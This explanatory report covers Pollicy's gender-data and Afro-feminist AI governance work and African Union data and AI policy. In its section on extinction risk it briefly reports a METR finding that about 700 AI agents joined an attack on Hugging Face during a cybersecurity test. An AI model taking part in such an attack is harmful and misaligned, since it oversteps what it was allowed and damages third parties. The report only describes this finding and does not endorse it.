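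### Into African Union policy

Pollicy has since tried to get these ideas into national policy through the AU Data Policy Framework, the African Union's 2022 guidance to member states on data governance. The framework calls for data systems that make women and other underrepresented groups visible and represent them fairly. Each state has to turn the framework into its own policies and laws, a process officials call domestication.

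Pollicy's *Advancing Gender Equality in Data Governance and Policymaking* lists a project that ran from April 2025 to February 2026. Pollicy's partner was the Innovation for Policy Foundation (i4Policy), which helps governments involve citizens in policymaking. The project was part of a wider one that the German agency GIZ coordinated.

The main product was a handbook, *Gender Data Futures*, which Bonnita, Iyer and Ayazika (2025) based on consultations in Uganda, Zambia and Côte d'Ivoire and a review meeting in Namibia. They found that Uganda's data protection law had no gender provisions apart from clauses on children, that Zambia's mentioned vulnerable people without defining them, and that Côte d'Ivoire's did not address gender at all. Pollicy presented the handbook at a data protection summit in Ghana in December 2025, hoping to encourage countries to adopt it, according to *Model Handbook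 Launch*, a notice from the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD.

The handbook sets eight goals, with actions and checklists for each. Its advice on surveys is the most practical. Pollicy's *Gender Data Futures* explains in the chapter on these goals that interviewers often ask the head of a household to answer for everyone in it, which leads to errors about women's lives. The handbook recommends involving women in survey design and training interviewers in gender-sensitive and ethical data collection.

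In April 2026, i4Policy published a shorter edition for policymakers. *Gender Data Futures* (Odhiambo, Masuud and colleagues, 2026) turns the goals into administrative steps, such as an ethics and gender risk check before a government approves any data project. It also addresses the two questions that the 2021 report left open, which were money and safety. It recommends a national budget line for gender and data governance, and paying for women's groups' transport, airtime and childcare when they take part. It does not estimate the cost, and its summary of the budgeting goal is a copy of the one for training. For safety, it recommends explicit consent, collecting as little data as possible, and special protection for politically sensitive data, including data on identity. These rules are sound for a government that wants to protect people, but they would do much less for a group that the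 government persecutes, because the same state would be enforcing them.

There is no public record of any state adopting the handbook. Pollicy's project listing put the work at the decision-making stage, one step before implementation, and showed no public proposals or comments. Some states were writing policies based on the AU framework before the handbook appeared. *The Gambia Moves Closer to Stronger Data Governance* (2025), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that participants in The Gambia endorsed a draft national data policy in July 2025. Mozambique began its reform process the same month, according to GIZ's *The Strategic Leap of Unifying Data Governance Frameworks in Africa*. Other organisations also advise governments on the framework, including CIPESA, a digital policy group based in Uganda (Nanfuka, 2025, *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance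 in African Countries*). If a later policy includes gender, it may therefore be hard to tell whose advice led to that.

Uganda is the best place to look for an effect, because Pollicy is based there and consulted officials and civil society for the handbook with help from the women's parliamentary association. The government launched a National Data Strategy in October 2026. allAfrica's *Why ICT Ministry Launched Uganda's National Data Strategy 2026-2031* (2026) credits UN Global Pulse and the UN Development Programme with the technical support. That does not rule out some influence from Pollicy's consultations.

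Masaba (2026) reports in *Uganda launches National Data Strategy* that the strategy needs 1.6 trillion Ugandan shillings over five years, and that the government expects to raise about a fifth of this by commercialising "value-added" data. This income could make data programmes less dependent on donors, but it would also give the government a financial reason to collect more data than it needs.

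## Policy papers and campaigning on African AI governance

Much of the data that African governments and companies collect now feeds AI systems, such as programs that recognise faces or score loan applicants. Pollicy published two papers in 2023 on how to govern these systems, and it has since campaigned on AI policy at the African Union. Both papers base their arguments on cases, mostly from press reports and other people's research, and contain no new survey or interviews.

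### Consent between unequal parties

In *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data* (2023), Sinha and Zulfa question the idea of consent, on which data protection laws rely heavily. In theory, consent is legitimate when two free and equal parties agree. Feminist writers on sexual violence ask whether one party had power over the other, and Sinha and Zulfa ask the same about data. Someone who installs an app cannot negotiate its terms. She may not understand the contract, may have seen so many consent requests that she no longer reads them, or may need the service too much to refuse.

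One of Sinha and Zulfa's examples is Uganda's digital identity card, the Ndaga Muntu, which Ugandans need for healthcare, welfare payments, passports and SIM cards. They rely on *Chased Away and Left to Die*, a 2021 human rights report, which found that a large share of adults had no card. Most of them lived in rural areas and struggled with the distance and cost involved in registering. Women were less likely than men to have a card, partly because they lacked the documents needed to apply.

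The case involves two different problems, though Sinha and Zulfa treat both as an absence of consent. People with a card could not freely refuse it, because they would have lost access to healthcare. Those without one could not get into the system at all, and a better consent form would not help them. They need closer registration offices, lower costs or hospitals that accept other documents. One of the paper's proposals, that services ask for only as much proof as the risk requires, would help both groups. For a low-risk service, an age range might be enough.

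### Data colonialism and extraction

Sinha and Zulfa also argue that the data economy drains value from Africa. Foreign companies collect data from African users, use it to sell advertising and build AI, and keep most of the profit. Because these companies also own the computing power, local firms struggle to catch up. Sinha and Zulfa cite a 2019 article by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias for the term "data colonialism", which other feminist critics of AI in Africa also use. In *Needs and Wants*, for example, Neaher recommends data licences that take account of who benefits later on.

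The paper extends the argument from data to labour, minerals and tax. In Kenya, a contractor for OpenAI paid workers about $1.32 an hour to label accounts of child abuse, murder and torture, so that ChatGPT could learn to detect such material. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, people earn a dollar or two a day digging for the cobalt used in phone and computer batteries. Kenya introduced a 1.5% tax on digital sales in 2021, hoping to raise up to 13.9 billion shillings in three years. The International Monetary Fund then backed a global tax deal that would have required Kenya to drop the tax.

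The first two cases are serious, but the remedies are better wages and safer mines, whoever owns the data. The tax case fits the argument better and includes a figure. It also suggests that a state can recover some of the value by taxing sales, without controlling the data. To show a net drain, Sinha and Zulfa would need to estimate what companies earn from African data and what Africans get in return, including free services, but they do not attempt this.

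They also complain that African women hardly appear in the datasets behind AI. This is compatible with the claim that companies extract Africans' data relentlessly. A company may hold years of a woman's browsing history, which is useful for advertising, while the developers of a medical system have no scans from women like her.

Their remedy is for communities to govern data together, through trusts or similar bodies that act for the people the data describes. They base this on Ubuntu, an African ethic that ties each person's humanity to that of others. Communities would also help decide what counts as harm. If a government wanted to regulate gig platforms, for example, officials would first talk with the workers, then group the problems they raised by theme and by the kinds of people affected, before defining the harms. They would repeat the process as new problems came up.

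This could reveal harms that officials would not think of, such as a pay formula that penalises women who avoid working at night. But Sinha and Zulfa do not explain who decides when workers disagree with each other or with customers. They say only that one theme may take priority or all may count equally, depending on the issue.

### Sorting AI systems by risk

The companion paper, *Towards Afro-feminist AI* (Sinha and Zulfa, 2023), is a more practical handbook for regulators. It lists questions to ask about any AI system, including whether people can refuse it, whether it predicts human behaviour and whether it is likely to affect women or groups at risk. The most important are how likely the system is to harm people and how severe the harm would be. The answers lead to one of four responses.

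| Likelihood of harm | Severity of harm | Typical case | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The state predicts people's behaviour from incomplete data, without a thorough impact assessment | Ban until the state fixes the problems |
| Low | High | Flood or crop-price forecasts from good data, where an error could ruin people who rely on them | State-run human rights impact assessment |
| High | Low | Pilot projects with unclear data and methods, or traffic management | Strong redress, with compensation even for a single victim |
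| Low | Low | Good data, clear methods and no direct effect on rights | Light regulation and industry codes |

Sinha and Zulfa say that if nobody can reasonably estimate how likely or severe the harm would be, the system should not be used until there is enough scientific evidence to do so.

Credit scoring is a good test of the scheme. African lenders increasingly use AI to score borrowers from "alternative data", such as phone records. No law obliges borrowers to accept this, but they will have no other option if every lender adopts it. The scores predict human behaviour, and Sinha and Zulfa consider harm both likely and severe. A score based on phone records might credit a husband with payments that his wife makes from a SIM card in his name.

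Credit scoring therefore belongs in the top row, and the table lists credit rating by the state among the systems to ban until the underlying problems are solved. In the accompanying text, Sinha and Zulfa suggest milder measures, including rules on which data lenders may use, compulsory pilot projects, and data standards certified by a joint committee of government and industry. The two positions are compatible if the ban applies to the state and the pilots to private lenders, or if the pilots are used to find out when to lift the ban. Sinha and Zulfa do not say which they intend, but a regulator would need to know because even a pilot involves decisions about real borrowers.

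The handbook also asks whether a system allows "retrospective adequation", a standard that Sinha developed in a project for Mozilla. It applies to systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, and requires the operator to give a human supervisor enough information about the model and its data to assess the case independently, by ordinary methods. For example, if a system refused a loan, a loan officer would look at the applicant's income and debts and judge whether the refusal was justified, without needing to know how the model reached its answer.

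This is a sensible standard for single decisions, and easier to meet than a full explanation of the model, but it would be less useful for detecting discrimination. An officer might find each refusal reasonable and never notice that the system turns down women more often than men with similar finances, because seeing that requires comparing many decisions. The handbook partly covers this with an equality duty, which would require public authorities to consider how to eliminate discrimination in everything they do. The duty would not bind a private lender unless the law extended it.

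Three design principles follow. People should be able to opt out of helping to design a system, and those who take part should be able to see what their feedback changed. The teams that buy AI for public bodies should include people from the communities that will use it. Developers should carry out gender impact assessments throughout a system's life.

Four short stories illustrate the handbook's concerns. In the most striking, a charity offers digital schooling in a refugee camp while its owner, a technology company, secretly uses the children's data to build a race detection system for border control. The story illustrates how including people in a dataset can harm them. The handbook labels this case "per se harmful", but it gives the same label to TikTok's influence on young people's cultural identity, for which it offers no evidence. The label does not match any row in the table, so it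 is of little help to a regulator.

### Extinction risk and present harm

The handbook opens by criticising warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. It cites a 2023 New York Times article about a survey of more than 700 academics and researchers, half of whom put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from future AI at 10% or more. Sinha and Zulfa object that both the fear and the hype are based on the idea that AI has "sentient, superhuman abilities", when the systems are essentially statistical models that run on very large amounts of data. They add that such "over-inflated fears" distract from more ordinary dangers, such as discrimination.

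In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more to begin with.

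This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It does not show whether attention to extinction risk takes money or officials' time away from other problems. That could matter more to an African ministry with two or three people working on AI than to a newspaper reader in London.

It is no longer reasonable to dismiss the risk of extinction from AI on the grounds that AI is only statistics, although the evidence does not show that extinction is likely. Statistical models have solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. They have also done damage, whether or not they are sentient. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during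 a cybersecurity test. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, while judging current models low-risk.

The handbook's own rules also count against its opening. Sinha and Zulfa write that if the possible harm is severe enough, "even low likelihood may warrant greater regulatory scrutiny". No harm is more severe than extinction. They also advise keeping a system out of use when nobody can estimate its risk. Applied to the most advanced AI, that rule would be stricter than many proposals from people who fear extinction. They could answer that their rules are for particular products, and that warnings of extinction are mostly about systems that do not exist yet. That answer works for a credit-scoring program, but not for a company about to train a more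 powerful model.

Pollicy's later campaigning has stayed focused on present harms. An open letter it organised in 2024 names propaganda and misinformation as risks of AI, and a joint call in 2025 concentrated on jobs, participation and resources. Neither repeats nor withdraws the claim about extinction. Pollicy's emphasis is reasonable for an organisation that works with people whom digital systems already exclude, even if the risk of extinction is real.

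### The open letter to the African Union

In February 2024, the African Union's Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, told the union's Commission to speed up work on an AI strategy. The Commission held online consultations at short notice from 19 to 24 April, and communications ministers endorsed the strategy in June. Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA), which campaigns for media freedom, then organised an open letter to the heads of state. Irene Mwendwa of Pollicy produced it with MISA's director, Tabani Moyo, and Kristophina Shilongo, a technology policy researcher. Mwendwa and Shilongo had worked on the subject before, at a session recorded in IGF's *WS 439 Afro-feminist AI Governance* (2022).

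MISA's *Open Letter to the AU Heads of State and Government*, dated 22 July 2024, applauds the strategy and makes three requests. It asks heads of state to adopt the strategy at their next assembly, along with a plan for digital development called the African Digital Compact. It asks the Commission's chairperson to press governments to carry out the AU Data Policy Framework. It also asks for it to be made easier for civil society groups to work with the union.

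The letter came too late to change the strategy, which the Executive Council had already adopted in Accra on 18 and 19 July. The letter does not mention the adoption. It could still have influenced what governments did next, since the strategy does not bind them.

Nearly 45 organisations and individuals signed, from both English- and French-speaking countries. They included content moderators, digital rights groups and Chinasa Okolo, who had advised the African Union on the strategy. Two of the individuals worked for Pollicy. The list shows that Pollicy can bring together a wide network of specialists at short notice, but it is a poor measure of public support.

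Shilongo, Pollicy and MISA later criticised the consultation in an essay, having still received no reply from the African Union. They argued that six days was too short and that the process did not meet the union's founding commitment to popular participation. They also admitted that several signatories had asked them for a copy of the strategy, so these people had probably endorsed a text they had not read. The three accepted responsibility for "further normalising the lack of transparency".

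In November 2024, Moyo spoke at a meeting in Cairo between the African Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to allAfrica, Moyo asked for a bottom-up approach to carrying out the strategy.

### What the African Union adopted

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has much in common with Pollicy's papers. It recommends assessing how AI systems affect women and other groups before and after they are introduced. It also proposes independent bodies that can offer redress, and public registers of the AI systems in use that explain whom they may affect and how to complain. It mentions Ubuntu, fair procurement and protection for gig workers.

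The overlap does not show that Pollicy influenced the strategy. The strategy cites UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment as best practice and credits UNESCO with technical support. UNESCO's member states had agreed on principles for AI ethics in 2021, two years before Pollicy's papers. Pollicy does not appear in the acknowledgements. Civil society may have had some effect, since many of the letter's signatories took part in the April consultation and MISA sent written comments, but readers cannot tell from the text which ideas came from whom.

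Pollicy's handbook would ban predictive policing until the data improved, whereas the African Union's continental AI strategy lists policing among the public services that AI could make better. Not all African experts share Pollicy's position. *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy*, from CIPIT, a Kenyan centre for technology law, also presents crime prediction as a way for police to use their resources well.

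The African Union and Pollicy also disagree about what is wrong with the data economy. The African Union acknowledges in its strategy that a handful of companies hold most data on Africans, but its main concern is that Africa has too little data and computing power to build AI. It wants more open data, more investment and faster adoption. Sinha and Zulfa worry more about who owns the data and who profits from it. A government could follow the strategy closely and still leave foreign companies in control.

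The strategy is mostly about development and present harms, but it also briefly calls for the Commission to lead African participation in debates on the "existential risks of AI". This shows that a policy can include both extinction risk and present harms, which the handbook presents as a choice.

### Campaigning since 2024

Pollicy's *Beyond the Global AI Summit on Africa* welcomes the first such summit, held in Kigali in April 2025, as a "much needed platform". The summit produced a declaration that aims to raise $60 billion, according to CIPESA's *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. Okolo's *AI is not Africa's savior*, published by Brookings, is more cautious and warns governments not to let hype about AI distract them from other development needs. This is the stronger part of the handbook's argument about distraction, because money a government spends on AI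 is not available for clinics.

Pollicy helped to write a response to the summit with CIPESA, MISA, Mozilla and others. CIPESA's *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans* (2025) presents the response's three priorities: decent AI jobs, meaningful public participation in governing AI, and resources for inclusive development. The first priority supports workers like the Kenyan data labellers. The response had 25 signatories in August 2025, fewer than the previous year's letter.

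In June 2025, Iyer joined government officials and the head of Smart Africa, an alliance for digital development, on a panel at a UN forum. They discussed how to secure an AI future that benefits Africa, according to IGF's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). African leaders have since put more weight on sovereignty. Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes for data sovereignty and digital Independence* (2026) describes their concern with who controls the continent's data and where it is stored.

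Digital sovereignty may not counter data colonialism as intended. Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, argues from research in Kenya that pursuing it can sometimes deepen dependence. For example, a state that buys a national data centre from a foreign supplier may need that supplier for repairs and upgrades for decades. State ownership may also not be enough. In Pollicy's own example, Uganda's identity system belongs to the state, but that did not help the people who could not get a card.

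National governments will decide how much of what the African Union recommends becomes law. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) examined 99 of the union's documents and public statements that deal with AI and found that most were broad, non-binding texts whose ambitions exceeded the means to achieve them. When the union adopted its continental AI strategy, Kenya and Uganda had no separate AI strategies and dealt with AI alongside other new technologies. The first phase of the continental strategy, which covers national strategies, funding and an advisory board, runs to the end of 2026. The union plans to review progress in 2027 and start the main projects in 2028.
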